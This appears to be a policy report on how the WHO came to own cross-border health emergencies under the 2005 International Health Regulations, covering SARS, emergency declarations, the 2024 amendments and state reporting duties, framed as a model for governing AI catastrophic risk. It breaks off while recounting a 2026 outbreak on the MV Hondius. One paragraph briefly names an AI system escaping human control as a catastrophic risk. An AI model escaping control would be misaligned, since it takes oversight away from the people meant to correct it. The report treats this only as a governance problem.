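# The World Health Organization as Owner of Cross-Border Health Emergencies under the 2005 International Health Regulations, and as a Model for AI Catastrophic Risk

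## How the WHO became responsible for outbreaks that cross borders

The International Health Regulations (2005) ("the Regulations") are the binding rules on disease outbreaks and other health dangers that may cross borders. The World Health Organization (WHO), the health agency of the United Nations, administers them. Countries must report such dangers to the WHO, and the head of the WHO can declare an international emergency. The Regulations took effect in June 2007 and replaced a much narrower set of rules with nineteenth-century origins.

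Outbreaks have long been able to spread from one country to another before anyone there knew of them. The government where an outbreak begins has the best information but often has a reason to keep quiet, because news of an epidemic drives away trade and visitors. Other governments want an early warning but cannot go and look for themselves. Someone outside both groups has to be responsible for noticing the danger and warning everyone else.

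This report calls a body the *owner* of a risk if the law names it as responsible, others must tell it of danger, it can raise the alarm on its own judgement, and it is accountable for failure. The term does not come from the Regulations. For its first half-century, the WHO met only some of these conditions for epidemics.

The WHO was founded in 1948, when its Constitution came into force. Its main policy-making body is the World Health Assembly, a yearly meeting of all member states that can adopt regulations. The Assembly elects the Director-General, who heads the Secretariat, the permanent staff based at the Geneva headquarters and in offices around the world. Governments therefore write the rules together, and the Director-General applies them from day to day and decides whether an international emergency exists.

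### Quarantine and trade

International rules on epidemics began largely as a way to reduce disruption to trade. Cholera swept Europe repeatedly after 1830, and each country responded with its own quarantine of ships and travellers, so merchants met different delays and costs at every port. In 1851 European governments held the first international sanitary conference in Paris, where they discussed cholera, plague and yellow fever. *From International Sanitary Conventions to Global Health Security* (Fidler, 2005) describes a bargain that changed little over the next 150 years. Governments promised to tell each other about outbreaks of named diseases, and in return they limited the restrictions they would place on ships, goods and travellers from the affected places. The convention of 1893 aimed to protect public health "without uselessly obstructing commercial transactions and passenger traffic",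 and later conventions set the maximum measures a government could impose.

The bargain mainly served Europe and North America. The first convention, in 1892, dealt with quarantine in the Suez Canal, and later ones covered the pilgrimage to Mecca in detail. The main convention did not include typhus and smallpox, which had long been common in Europe, until 1926.

Governments soon saw that reports would travel better through a central office, and in 1907 they founded the Office International d'Hygiène Publique. The office could handle reports but not make rules, so every change to the rules needed a new treaty, which bound only the states that joined it. By 1947 the United States Department of State was complaining that some countries on major sea and air routes still followed obsolete conventions of 1912, 1926 and 1933, and that others had joined none.

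The WHO's Constitution allowed the Assembly to adopt regulations that bind every member that does not reject them. In 1951 the Assembly used this power to adopt the International Sanitary Regulations, which replaced twelve earlier agreements and covered six diseases: plague, cholera, yellow fever, smallpox, typhus and relapsing fever. The Assembly renamed the regulations the International Health Regulations in 1969, and the list of diseases shrank over the years. When smallpox came off the list in 1981, after its eradication, only plague, cholera and yellow fever remained, the same three diseases that diplomats had discussed in 1851.

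### What the old rules could not do

The WHO now met the first two conditions of ownership, because the law named it as the body to receive reports and required states to send them. But it could do very little when a state failed to report, because the 1969 rules let it act only on information from the government of the affected country. Fidler found that governments routinely failed to report outbreaks and routinely imposed trade and travel restrictions that the rules forbade. The restrictions help explain the failure to report, since a government that expected its neighbours to overreact had good reason to stay silent. The WHO published news of a listed disease that the affected state had not reported only once, during a cholera outbreak in Guinea in 1970, and the Director-General admitted at the time that the regulations did not support what he had done.

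When HIV/AIDS appeared, states had no duty to report cases because the disease was not on the fixed list. Health officials considered adding it but decided against it, partly because states were already ignoring their duties. Some countries then began to require travellers to carry certificates showing they did not have AIDS. The WHO objected that states could require only the health documents mentioned in the regulations. Governments generally ignored the objection. Fidler thinks the WHO's reading was poor because it would have outlawed certificates for any new disease, even where science justified them.

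In May 1995 the Assembly asked the Director-General to revise the regulations, which took ten years. A draft of January 1998 replaced the list of diseases with a list of syndromes, such as acute respiratory or acute haemorrhagic illness, so that states could report a pattern of symptoms without waiting for a laboratory to identify the cause. In field trials, countries had difficulty reporting syndromes, and the WHO could not attach preset control measures to them. By February 2001 the WHO had dropped the idea in favour of a broader duty to report any public health risk of urgent international concern, and its planners had begun to consider chemical and nuclear dangers as well. The 1998 draft also proposed an arbitration committee that could issue binding rulings on disputes over trade and travel restrictions, but this proposal was dropped early.

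From the late 1990s, before the 1969 rules were revised, the Secretariat gathered reports of outbreaks from the press, the internet and private organisations. In 2000 it formally launched the Global Outbreak Alert and Response Network, which connects existing networks of experts and laboratories. Between January 1998 and March 2002 the WHO and its partners investigated 538 outbreaks in 132 countries. WHO officials sometimes claimed that the 1969 rules provided the legal framework for this work. Fidler rejects this claim because the rules did not authorise the WHO to collect information from unofficial sources or on diseases they did not list.

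### SARS, 2003

Severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS), a new and often fatal pneumonia, tested this improvised system. The WHO's *Severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS)* (2003) dates the first known case to 16 November 2002 in Foshan, a city in the southern Chinese province of Guangdong. A Canadian search engine that scans the world's news for the WHO picked up some of the earliest signs. When the WHO made inquiries in December, the Chinese health ministry reported 23 influenza cases in a pattern it considered normal for the season. The WHO received the ministry's first official report of the outbreak, which gave 305 cases and 5 deaths, on 11 February 2003, 87 days after the first known case. The WHO's *Acute respiratory syndrome* (2003), a public notice issued three days later, relayed the Chinese authorities' assurance that the outbreak was coming under control.

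On 21 February a sick doctor from Guangdong checked into a hotel in Hong Kong. He infected at least twelve other guests and visitors on his floor, and within days some of them had started outbreaks in hospitals in Hong Kong, Hanoi and Singapore. Another guest took the disease home to Toronto.

Concealment accounts for only part of the 87 days. The disease was also unknown, and its first symptoms resemble those of many common illnesses. The delay over access is harder to excuse. WHO staff in Beijing had been working with the government since 11 February, but a WHO team did not get permission to visit Guangdong until 2 April, seven weeks later. None of this broke the 1969 rules on notification, because SARS was not on the list of diseases that countries had to report.

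The WHO raised the alarm largely on evidence from outside mainland China. On 28 February Carlo Urbani, a WHO doctor in Hanoi, notified its regional office of unusual pneumonia cases in a hospital there. The WHO issued a global alert on 12 March and an emergency travel advisory on 15 March, by which time it knew of more than 150 cases. On 2 April it advised people to consider postponing trips to Hong Kong and Guangdong. According to PBS NewsHour's *Travel Warning Issued Due to Flu-Like Illness* (2003), the WHO had never before warned travellers away from a place because of a disease.

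The legal basis for that advice was weak. The 1969 rules did not apply to SARS. Article 23 of the WHO's Constitution gives the Assembly, not the Secretariat, a general power to make recommendations to members, and no rule set out when the Secretariat could advise travellers to avoid a named place in an emergency. Fidler notes that the advice also differed in some respects from what the WHO had been proposing for the new regulations.

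In May 2003, while the outbreak was still under way, the WHO claimed that the March alert had worked. It said that after the alert, every country with imported cases, apart from provinces in China, had either prevented further spread or kept it very low. The WHO was judging its own performance, and its claim does not separate the effect of its advice from the effect of isolation and contact tracing in hospitals. The Assembly nonetheless endorsed the WHO's response later that month and called for the revision to be finished. SARS eventually infected about 8,100 people and killed 774.

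### The 2005 text

A full draft appeared in January 2004, and more than 500 delegates from over 150 states came to the first negotiating session that November. After two more sessions they agreed on a text, which the Assembly adopted on 23 May 2005. It came into force on 15 June 2007.

The largest change was in what the rules cover. The WHO's *International Health Regulations (IHR 2005)* (2005) defines disease as any illness or medical condition, "irrespective of origin or source", that could do significant harm to humans. The Regulations can therefore cover chemical leaks, radiological accidents and previously unknown infections. Some states objected that other treaties and agencies already dealt with chemical and nuclear accidents. The WHO commissioned a legal study, written mainly by Fidler, that found few real conflicts. The final text adds duties to cooperate. For example, the WHO must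 immediately inform the International Atomic Energy Agency if a report concerns that agency's field.

Deliberate attacks were more contentious. An article in the drafts would have required a state that found signs of a deliberate biological, chemical or radiological attack on its territory to tell the WHO what it knew. The United States wanted to keep the article, but Brazil and Iran wanted it removed, and there was wider concern that the WHO would lose its political neutrality if arms control became part of its work. Negotiators settled on Article 7, which does not mention intent and requires a state to share information on any unexpected or unusual event that may amount to an international emergency, whatever its source. Fidler concludes that suspected attacks fall under the Regulations, though the WHO deals only with the health consequences and has no role in deciding whether a state has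 broken an arms treaty.

The Regulations also gave the WHO the powers it had lacked in 1970 and improvised in 2003. It may use unofficial reports, but must first seek confirmation from the state concerned. The Director-General may declare an international emergency and issue temporary recommendations, which are non-binding advice to states. States must build core capacities to detect, assess and respond to outbreaks at home. These changes met the third condition of ownership. The fourth depends on politics, because the Director-General answers to the Assembly and the Regulations set no penalty for raising the alarm too late or too early.

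### Consent by silence

Under ordinary treaty law, a rule binds a state only after the state has expressly agreed to it. The WHO's Constitution makes an exception for certain subjects. Article 21 allows the Assembly to adopt regulations on, among other things, procedures to prevent the international spread of disease. Under Article 22, those regulations take effect for every member once the Assembly has given notice of them, except for members that reject them or enter reservations (acceptance with stated exceptions) before a deadline. States had 18 months from the Director-General's notice to object to the 2005 Regulations, which came into force 24 months after the notice. A state that did nothing became a State Party, meaning a country bound by the Regulations.

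Members had agreed to this procedure when they joined the WHO, so the text could take effect without each country's parliament ratifying it. The WHO's *International Health Regulations (2005)*, an overview of the third edition, lists 196 States Parties, including all 194 WHO members at the time. Palestine became the 197th in December 2025.

Wide coverage did not guarantee that states would obey. The 1951 and 1969 rules had also bound states that stayed silent, and governments had ignored them for decades. The method has also caused problems with amendments, which bind states that do not reject them in time. In 2022 the Assembly cut the time for rejecting future amendments from 18 months to 10. Eleven States Parties, including the United States, Germany and Brazil, then rejected the amendments that the Assembly adopted in 2024. Seven of them said they first needed parliamentary approval and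 would withdraw their rejections once they had it. Since the amendments took effect for most countries in September 2025, States Parties have been bound by different versions of the Regulations.

People concerned with AI catastrophic risk, meaning very large-scale harm from the misuse of an AI system or from a system escaping human control, look to this precedent because they see a similar problem. An AI system built in one country could do damage in many others, while the company that built it and its government know most about the danger and may have commercial or strategic reasons to say little. No international body now has the responsibility for AI that the WHO has for outbreaks. Governments have no worldwide obligation to report a dangerous AI incident, and no international official has the legal power to declare an AI emergency. The WHO's route to near-universal coverage would also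 be hard to repeat. The 2005 regulations bound every member state that did not reject them, because states had accepted this procedure, set out in Article 22 of the WHO's constitution, when they joined. No organisation for AI has a similar clause in its constitution.

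## Who declares an international health emergency, and how

The Director-General of the WHO alone decides whether there is an international health emergency, formally called a "public health emergency of international concern". The Regulations set out the conditions for declaring one, the people the Director-General must consult and the advice that must follow. States cannot vote on the decision or block it. The 2024 amendments added a higher level of alert and changed parts of the procedure, but the Director-General still makes the final decision.

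### The conditions for an emergency

To be an international health emergency under Article 1, an event must be extraordinary, pose a public health risk to other states through the international spread of disease, and potentially require a coordinated international response. Seasonal influenza crosses borders every year and kills many people, but it would not normally qualify because it is expected.

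The 2005 Regulations do not define "extraordinary", and they set no minimum number of cases, deaths or affected countries. Because the conditions require only a risk and a potential need, the Director-General can declare an emergency before a disease has left the country where it began. An "event" can also be an occurrence that creates a potential for disease, so nobody needs to have fallen ill.

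Under Article 12 the Director-General must consider five things when deciding:

- the information that the affected state provides;
- the decision instrument, which is the four-question test that states use to decide whether to notify the WHO;
- the advice of the Emergency Committee, a group of outside experts;
- scientific principles and the available evidence;
- the risk to human health, the risk of international spread and the risk of interference with international traffic.

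Article 12 does not rank the factors that the Director-General must consider. They include the risk of interference with international traffic, which fits awkwardly with Article 1, which does not make disruption to travel and trade a condition of an emergency. Lawyers who disagree about how much discretion the Director-General has can each find support in this part of the text.

### With or without the affected state's agreement

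The formal process begins when the Director-General comes to a preliminary view that an emergency is occurring. Until then, Article 12 does not require any consultation, and no state can demand a decision. Before this point, WHO staff usually pick up a signal or receive a state's notification, check it with the state and carry out a rapid risk assessment, according to *Current practice in implementing the IHR provisions*, a slide presentation by Dolea, the head of the WHO unit that administers the Regulations. They then consider whether the Director-General should convene an Emergency Committee.

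Once the Director-General thinks there is an emergency, he or she consults the state where the event is occurring. If the state agrees, the Director-General asks the committee to advise on suitable temporary recommendations. If the Director-General and the state do not agree within 48 hours, Article 49 sets the procedure. The Director-General convenes the committee and invites the state to present its views, but the state cannot ask to postpone the meeting to prepare. The committee then gives its advice, and the Director-General makes the final determination.

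| Situation | What the Director-General must ask the committee |
|---|---|
| The Director-General sees no emergency | Nothing, though the Director-General may still ask for its views |
| The Director-General sees an emergency and the state agrees | Which temporary recommendations to issue |
| They do not agree within 48 hours | Whether there is an emergency, and which recommendations to issue |
| The Director-General wants to change, extend or end recommendations | Its views on the proposed change |
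| The Director-General considers the emergency over | Whether to end it |

The Regulations are unclear about whether the committee must meet before a declaration that the affected state supports. Article 12 lists the committee's advice among the things the Director-General must consider, which suggests that a meeting should always come first. But the article's provision for cases where the state agrees mentions the committee's views only on recommendations. For years this had no practical importance, because Directors-General always waited for a committee. According to Völkerrechtsblog's *A Lesson Not Learned* (2026), the emergency declared on 17 May 2026 over Ebola in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda was the first that a Director-General declared before a committee had met.

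Because of the 48-hour limit, an affected state can delay a declaration only briefly. *The World Health Organization's Emergency Powers* (Eccleston-Turner and Villarreal, 2022) points out that the WHO can declare an emergency in a state's territory against its express wishes.

As amended, Article 12 refers to the "State(s) Party(ies)" where an event is occurring, because an outbreak may already have reached several countries. It does not specify what happens if one of them agrees and another objects. Presumably there is then no consensus, and the committee must meet.

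### The Emergency Committee

The Director-General appoints a roster of experts, including one at the request of each State Party. For each event, the Director-General chooses a committee from this roster, or from the WHO's other expert panels where appropriate, based on the expertise required and fair geographical representation. Under Article 48, at least one member should be an expert nominated by an affected state. The Director-General also decides how long committee members serve and may appoint technical advisers.

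Dolea lists 18 members and 12 advisers on the COVID-19 committee, 16 members and 8 advisers on the mpox committee, and 11 members and one adviser on the polio committee. Four of the polio members also sat on the COVID-19 committee. The committees used to meet by teleconference and have met by video call since COVID-19. The WHO assesses conflicts of interest for each meeting.

An Emergency Committee gives its views only when the Director-General asks for them. The Director-General sets the agenda, supplies the information and proposes the recommendations for comment. Members elect their own chair and prepare a summary report, and they do not have to agree. After COVID-19, a Review Committee (an expert body that examines how the Regulations work) recommended that Emergency Committees should not have to reach a consensus but should record any disagreement. Their reports now do this without naming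 who held which view.

The Director-General has a great deal of influence over the committee's advice, because he or she picks the advisers and frames the question. The main safeguard is that the Director-General must send the committee's views to all States Parties and later publish them. Under the 2024 amendments, the Director-General must also send States Parties the committee's composition and the evidence behind any recommendations. The committee's advice is not binding, and the Director-General declared an emergency over mpox in July 2022 although the members had not reached a consensus.

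By the middle of 2023, Directors-General had convened committees for ten events and declared an emergency for seven of them. The other three were Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS), yellow fever in 2016 and the 2018 Ebola outbreak in Équateur, in western Congo.

### Temporary recommendations and the end of an emergency

After declaring an emergency, the Director-General must issue temporary recommendations. Under Article 1 these must be limited in time and specific to the risk. They can address the affected state or any other state and cover people, baggage, cargo, vehicles, goods and parcels. The examples in Article 18 range from advising no specific measures, through medical examinations, vaccination and quarantine, to refusing entry to infected people and destroying contaminated cargo when no treatment will work. Under Article 17 the Director-General must consider the views of the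 states directly concerned, the committee's advice and the scientific evidence. The Director-General must also consider measures that restrict trade and travel no more than reasonable alternatives that would protect health equally well.

All seven emergencies in Dolea's comparison led to recommendations on surveillance and public health response, and five led to recommendations on international travellers. In April 2021 the temporary recommendations on COVID-19 also called on states to regulate wet markets more strictly and to discourage the sale or import of wild animals that could pass diseases to humans. Eccleston-Turner and Villarreal note that this advice went beyond the emergency itself to address deeper causes of outbreaks, which Article 15 does not explicitly mention.

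Temporary recommendations expire after three months. The Director-General can extend them for up to three months at a time, but not beyond the second World Health Assembly after the declaration. Since the Assembly normally meets in May, this limit falls between one and two years after the declaration.

The time limit on temporary recommendations proved too short for polio, which the Director-General declared an emergency on 5 May 2014, and for COVID-19, declared an emergency on 30 January 2020. In both cases the Assembly endorsed the continued use of temporary recommendations. Article 15 does not provide for such an exception, so the Assembly in effect set aside a limit in its own rules by a simple decision. In May 2023 the polio committee held its 35th meeting, and the Director-General again decided that the emergency continued. The 2024 amendments kept the limit.

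For long-running risks, the WHO can instead issue standing recommendations under Article 16, which are also non-binding but are meant for routine use. The Director-General must first seek the views of a Review Committee and then submit the recommendations to the next Assembly. In 2023 the emergency committee on mpox advised that standing recommendations had become more suitable, and the Director-General planned to seek advice on them for COVID-19 as well.

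Before ending an emergency, the Director-General consults the affected states and hears the committee. An affected state can also propose ending it and put its case to the committee. The 2005 text had no criteria for ending an emergency, so the committees on COVID-19 and mpox considered the disease's severity and spread. The amended Article 12 allows the Director-General to end an emergency when it no longer meets the definition in Article 1. Recommendations can outlast the emergency if they are meant to prevent or quickly detect a recurrence. The Director-General ended the mpox emergency on 11 May 2023 and issued new temporary recommendations.

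### What a declaration does not do

A declaration does not oblige states to follow the WHO's advice. Article 43 allows states to go further than the recommendations if they can justify their measures on health grounds. Eccleston-Turner and Villarreal find that since 2007 the WHO has used temporary recommendations to advise against trade and travel restrictions, and that governments have often quickly closed their borders anyway.

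A declaration also does not give the WHO any additional funding. Whether money follows depends on what governments and other donors choose to give.

Declaring an emergency does not give the WHO a right to enter the affected country. Under the 2005 text, the WHO could offer to send experts but needed a request from the state to send them. The amended Article 13 also lets it send them if the state accepts its offer. If a state refuses help with assessing an event, the WHO can share what it knows with other governments. The 2005 text allowed this ("may") when the risk is large enough, and the amended text recommends it ("should").

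A declaration lifts a restriction on what the WHO can share. Until the Director-General declares an emergency, the WHO must keep much of what states report to it from general circulation among other governments, unless it has confirmed international spread or one of a few other exceptions applies.

A declaration's other main effect is to draw attention. Eccleston-Turner (2020), in *The Declaration of a Public Health Emergency of International Concern*, calls it a "clarion call" for political, financial and technical support. But Eccleston-Turner and Villarreal describe a growing perception among member states and WHO staff that a declaration is a punishment for failing to control an outbreak or share information. This is a serious problem because the system depends on the affected state's cooperation, and the WHO's strongest signal may make that state less willing to cooperate.

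Under the 2024 amendments, a declaration creates some new duties, mostly for the WHO. The WHO must work to remove barriers to fair and timely access to vaccines, medicines and other health products, and its Director-General must publish assessments of what countries need and what is available. States undertake to support this work, but only "subject to applicable law and available resources".

### The pandemic emergency

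The World Health Assembly's *Strengthening preparedness for and response to public health emergencies* (2024), the resolution that adopted the amendments, created the higher level of alert. A pandemic emergency is an international emergency that a communicable disease causes and that meets all of these further conditions:

- it has spread widely to and within several states, or there is a high risk that it will;
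- it exceeds the capacity of health systems in those states to respond, or there is a high risk that it will;
- it causes substantial social or economic disruption, including to international traffic and trade, or there is a high risk that it will;
- it calls for a fast, fair and more closely coordinated international response that draws in every part of government and society.

The Director-General can act before hospitals are full because the definition of a pandemic emergency includes high risk. A chemical or radiological accident could be an international emergency but never a pandemic emergency, which must involve a communicable disease. The last condition depends on what response the event needs, so it leaves the Director-General a good deal of judgement.

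After determining that an international emergency exists, the Director-General must consider the same five matters again and decide whether it is also a pandemic emergency, which has no separate procedure.

The higher level adds very little in law. The amended articles apply to an international emergency "including a pandemic emergency", so the rules are the same at both levels. The recommendations are still advice and still expire after three months, and the new duties on access to health products apply to every international emergency. The three-part definition of an international emergency and the rule that the Director-General makes the final determination remain as they were in 2005, since neither is among the changed passages set out in the European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2024).

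The amendment mainly gives a legal meaning to "pandemic", a word that governments and the public already understood. The 2005 text did not define the term. When the WHO described COVID-19 as a pandemic on 11 March 2020, almost six weeks after declaring an international emergency, the description had no formal effect under the Regulations.

There is some evidence that the word "pandemic", or the conditions that led the WHO to use it, mattered more to governments than the earlier declaration. Lundgren, Klamberg and colleagues (2020), in *Emergency Powers in Response to COVID-19*, found that 101 of 180 countries declared a national state of emergency between January and June 2020, nearly all of them between early March and early April. Very few did so in the weeks after the international declaration in January. The study does not show that the WHO's use of the word caused the change, because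 the virus was spreading quickly at the same time. The study also found that governments tended to follow others in their region. A national state of emergency is also a domestic legal step that the WHO had not asked for in January.

### The all-or-nothing objection

Critics have long complained that the Regulations provide a single alarm that is either on or off. Lundgren and colleagues report this criticism and another, that the assessment behind the alarm is opaque. An outbreak may need more staff and money well before it meets the conditions in Article 1. A decision not to declare an emergency may also reassure governments that should be preparing.

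On 23 January 2020 the committee advised that the COVID-19 outbreak was not an international emergency, though its members had been divided the day before. One week later it advised that the outbreak was an emergency, and the Director-General declared one. Until then, the Director-General could not issue temporary recommendations, although experts already considered the outbreak serious enough to keep under urgent review.

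The WHO has other ways to warn governments. It grades emergencies to organise its own response, publishes Disease Outbreak News and posts information on a site for States Parties. In Dolea's slides, the announcement that an Emergency Committee will meet counts as an alert in itself. On that view, governments received a warning about MERS when a committee first met in July 2013. The committee's work continued until September 2015 without a declaration.

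This answers only part of the objection. Learning that experts are about to meet does not help a health ministry decide what to do, and the Director-General can issue temporary recommendations only after a declaration.

The Review Committee on COVID-19 proposed that the WHO issue a World Alert and Response Notice for an event that fell short of an international emergency but still needed an urgent response. The notice would contain the WHO's risk assessment and the specific actions needed to stop the event from becoming a global crisis, and could include a call for more international help. States were still discussing the idea in 2023, but the amendments they adopted in 2024 do not include it.

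The Regulations now have two levels of alert, and the new one, the pandemic emergency, is above the old one. It does nothing for an outbreak that is still small enough to contain, when an earlier alert would help most. A lower level would have had a drawback too, since a cautious Director-General might have chosen the milder notice when a full declaration was due. Even so, the proposed notice would have provided an earlier alert, which the pandemic emergency does not.

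### Law, science or politics

Scholars disagree about what kind of decision the Director-General is making. In *Declaring a Public Health Emergency of International Concern*, Eccleston-Turner and Wenham (2021) hold that clear legislation governs what counts as an emergency. But they argue that the declaration has become increasingly politicised, and that the legal criteria now appear to come second to its political purpose or result.

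The wording of the Regulations gives this view some support. Under Article 12 the Director-General "shall determine" whether an event is an emergency in accordance with the criteria, and Article 1 does not mention the effects of declaring one. If only the criteria matter, the Director-General should not consider whether a declaration will attract money, damage trade or offend a government. In practice people do consider such effects, as in 2019, when members of the committee on Ebola in eastern Congo cited the possible effects on travel and trade as a disadvantage of declaring an emergency.

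The opposing argument is that the criteria are too open to settle a difficult case. Lundgren and colleagues, citing the international lawyers Pedro Villarreal and Gian Luca Burci, write that the criteria are difficult to frame in purely legal terms. Two careful lawyers could agree on every fact about an outbreak and still disagree about whether it was extraordinary. Article 12 also requires the Director-General to assess the risk of interference with international traffic, so economic effects may be relevant. Supporters of the stricter reading can answer that this means disruption from the disease, not from other governments' reactions to a declaration, but the text does not specify which.

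The Director-General must consider scientific evidence, and the committee's experts can estimate how quickly a disease is spreading and how many people it kills. But they cannot determine scientifically how much risk to other countries justifies an alarm, especially in the first weeks, when there is little evidence.

The legal scholar J. Benton Heath addressed this mixture of expertise and power after the Ebola epidemic in West Africa. As Eccleston-Turner and Villarreal summarise his article, Heath distinguishes claims to authority based on knowledge, which the WHO in particular makes, from actual decision-making. He treats emergency power as authority that states have delegated, and argues that its use should respect certain principles of public law. Eccleston-Turner and Villarreal object that he does not explain precisely how this power leads to specific acts. They concentrate on acts that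 have a basis in a legal instrument and influence or constrain governments, even without binding them. The WHO's 2003 travel warnings over SARS were not binding but still damaged the political and economic interests of the places concerned.

Courts have almost no role in holding the Director-General to account, which matters if the decision is partly political. Only states can be parties to contested cases at the International Court of Justice. The court can also give advisory opinions, but it cannot enforce the law against the WHO. Eccleston-Turner and Villarreal find that attempts to sue international organisations in national courts have failed because the organisations have immunity. Under Article 56 of the Regulations, a dispute between the WHO and a state goes to the Health Assembly, not to a court.

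A failure to act is even harder to challenge. In *The Law of Responsibility and the World Health Organisation*, Eccleston-Turner and McArdle examine the late declaration over Ebola in 2014 under the international law of responsibility, which deals with the consequences of breaking international law. In earlier work, they argued that a power to act in an emergency brings a responsibility to use it when necessary. Eccleston-Turner and Villarreal acknowledge that the law on failing to use such powers is much less developed than the law on misusing them, and that no suitable court exists to hear either kind of case. Some lawyers would apply principles from domestic administrative law, including later review of decisions, but states and international organisations have given this approach little recognition. In practice, the WHO has answered mainly to inquiries held after the event.

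Governments amended the Regulations in 2024 but left the Director-General to decide whether to declare an emergency. They did not give themselves a vote on declarations or create a court to review them. The World Health Assembly asked the Director-General to develop the risk assessment approach that informs these decisions and to review it regularly in consultation with member states, so governments can influence the method and see more of the reasons.

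## What states must report and do, and how well they comply

The Director-General depends on governments for most of the facts behind a declaration, so the Regulations give every State Party duties that apply even when there is no emergency. A state must build the means to detect outbreaks. It must also assess suspicious events, notify the WHO of any that may amount to an international emergency, and answer the WHO's questions. If it restricts travel or trade more than the WHO advises, it must justify doing so.

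States that rejected the 2024 amendments still follow the earlier wording of these duties, which asks slightly less of them.

| Duty | Where it appears | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Build core capacities | Articles 5 and 13, Annex 1 | Five years, with possible extensions |
| Assess reports of urgent events | Annex 1 | 48 hours |
| Notify the WHO of a possible international emergency | Article 6 | 24 hours after assessing the event |
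| Answer a WHO request to verify a report | Article 10 | 24 hours |
| Tell the WHO of a risk abroad that imported or exported cases reveal | Article 9 | 24 hours after receiving the evidence, as far as practicable |
| Report restrictions that go beyond WHO advice | Article 43 | 48 hours after introducing them |

### Core capacities

Annex 1 of the 2005 Regulations sets out the minimum that each level of a health system must be able to do. Local health workers must be able to detect more illness or death than expected for the time and place, report it immediately and begin basic control measures. District or provincial officials must be able to confirm these reports and pass urgent ones to the national authorities, who must assess them within 48 hours. The national authorities also need laboratories, specialist staff, an emergency plan and a direct line to officials who can approve control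 measures, all available around the clock. Designated airports and ports must be able to assess sick travellers and quarantine people who may be carrying a disease.

Under the 2024 amendments, which the European Commission sets out article by article, states must now also be able to prevent outbreaks, give people access to health services and products during them, and counter misinformation. Local services must involve communities in their preparations.

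States had five years to build these capacities, so the first deadline was June 2012 for countries bound by the Regulations since June 2007. A state that explained its need and submitted a plan could take two more years. In exceptional circumstances the Director-General could grant up to another two, which moved the last possible date to June 2016. A state with an extension must report on its progress every year. The Regulations set no consequence for missing the final deadline.

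States have a much firmer duty to build capacities than to help each other pay for them. Every state, however poor, "shall" develop its capacities, but Article 44 commits states to help each other only "to the extent possible". The WHO must assist a state that asks. The 2024 amendments created a Coordinating Financial Mechanism to look for money, but they do not set an amount that any government must contribute.

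### Notifying the WHO

Each state must have a National IHR Focal Point, an office that the WHO can reach at any hour. The focal point sends the state's urgent messages to the WHO and gathers information from ministries, ports, clinics and hospitals, but Article 4 gives it no power over them. The 2024 amendments therefore added a National IHR Authority, which must coordinate how the whole government carries out the Regulations. One office can fill both roles, and the amendments leave the authority's powers to national law, so a government could comply by giving an existing office a second title.

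The 24-hour limit for notifying the WHO starts when national authorities have assessed the event, not when the first patient falls ill. They have 48 hours to assess an urgent report, so up to three days can pass between the report reaching them and the state notifying the WHO. The earlier stages have no fixed limit. Local workers must report "immediately", but the Regulations cannot set a deadline for detecting an event.

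After notifying the WHO of an event, a state must continue under Article 6 to send timely and sufficiently detailed information, including laboratory results, the source of the risk, the numbers of cases and deaths, and the control measures in use. When necessary, it must also report the difficulties it faces and the support it needs. The same rules apply to unexpected or unusual events under Article 7.

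Some events are too unclear for a state to assess. Under Article 8 of the 2005 text, a state "may" keep the WHO informed of such events and consult it about what to do. The amended article changes "may" to "should", which is still not a duty, although information is most likely to be incomplete in the first days of an outbreak.

### The decision instrument

The decision instrument in Annex 2 separates events into three groups. Four diseases always require notification, even for a single case:

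- smallpox;
- poliomyelitis caused by wild-type poliovirus;
- human influenza caused by a new subtype;
- SARS.

A second list covers diseases that have already spread quickly across borders with serious effects: cholera, pneumonic plague, yellow fever, viral haemorrhagic fevers (such as Ebola, Lassa and Marburg), West Nile fever, and diseases of special national or regional concern (such as dengue). A state must work through four questions when one of these diseases appears, or when any other event of potential international concern occurs, including one with an unknown cause. The 2024 amendments single out clusters of severe acute respiratory disease of unknown or novel cause, a description that fits the first weeks of SARS and COVID-19.

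The four questions, which the Government of Canada's *Canada and the International Health Regulations* and other national guidance set out, ask whether:

1. the event has a serious effect on public health;
2. it is unusual, or nobody expected it;
3. there is a significant risk that it will spread to other countries;
4. there is a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade because of it.

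A state must notify the WHO if it answers yes to any two of the four questions, according to the Pan American Health Organization, the WHO's regional office for the Americas. Under the flowchart in the WHO's *Decision Instrument for the Assessment and Notification of Events*, a state with fewer than two yeses should not notify yet, and should reassess when it knows more.

States must notify WHO of a serious and unusual outbreak even if nobody expects it to cross a border. The fourth question makes other governments' likely reactions a reason to report, although fear of those reactions has long kept governments silent.

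The main weakness is that the state answers the questions about itself. The instrument does not define "serious" or "significant" in numbers, so a government that wants to avoid notifying can answer no. The WHO cannot overrule the answer, though it can look for information elsewhere.

### Information from other sources

Article 9 allows the WHO to use unofficial reports, such as those from newspapers, laboratories, private organisations or other governments. It must first assess them by accepted epidemiological methods, then consult the state where the event is reportedly happening and try to obtain verification. It may keep the source confidential only where it can justify doing so.

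Article 9 also requires states to report health risks outside their own borders. If a country finds a sick traveller, an infected insect or contaminated goods that point to a risk elsewhere, it should inform the WHO within 24 hours. The WHO can therefore learn of an outbreak that a government is hiding if a traveller from that country falls ill abroad.

Under Article 10, the WHO must ask the state concerned to verify an unofficial report of a possible international emergency. Within 24 hours, the state must reply or at least acknowledge the request, and supply whatever public health information is available. The WHO must also offer to help assess the risk. If the state declines and the WHO shares what it knows with other governments, the WHO must take the state's views into account.

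Article 11 governs how the WHO shares information that states have supplied themselves. The WHO must send other governments, in confidence, what they need to respond to a risk. It may circulate a state's notifications and consultations more widely if that state agrees, or once the WHO has declared an international emergency or confirmed international spread. It may also do so if control measures are unlikely to work, if the state lacks the capacity to carry them out, or if the movement of travellers or goods requires immediate international control measures.

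The WHO must consult the state before releasing the information. It may inform the public only if other information about the event is already public and people need an authoritative account.

These limits protect the information in a government's notification, but the WHO must make unofficial reports available to States Parties. A government that expects the news to leak may do better to notify, because it can give its own account first and in confidence. The advantage is smaller for a government that thinks it can keep the outbreak secret.

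### The MV *Hondius*, 2026

The MV *Hondius*, a Dutch-flagged expedition ship, left Ushuaia in Argentina on 1 April 2026 with people of 23 nationalities on board. A WHO (2026) notice of 4 May describes what followed. A male passenger fell ill within days and died on the ship on 11 April without being tested for infection. A woman who had been in close contact with him went ashore ill at Saint Helena, a British territory, on 24 April. She flew to Johannesburg the next day and died on 26 April. A third passenger developed pneumonia and went to intensive care in South Africa by way of Ascension Island, also a British territory.

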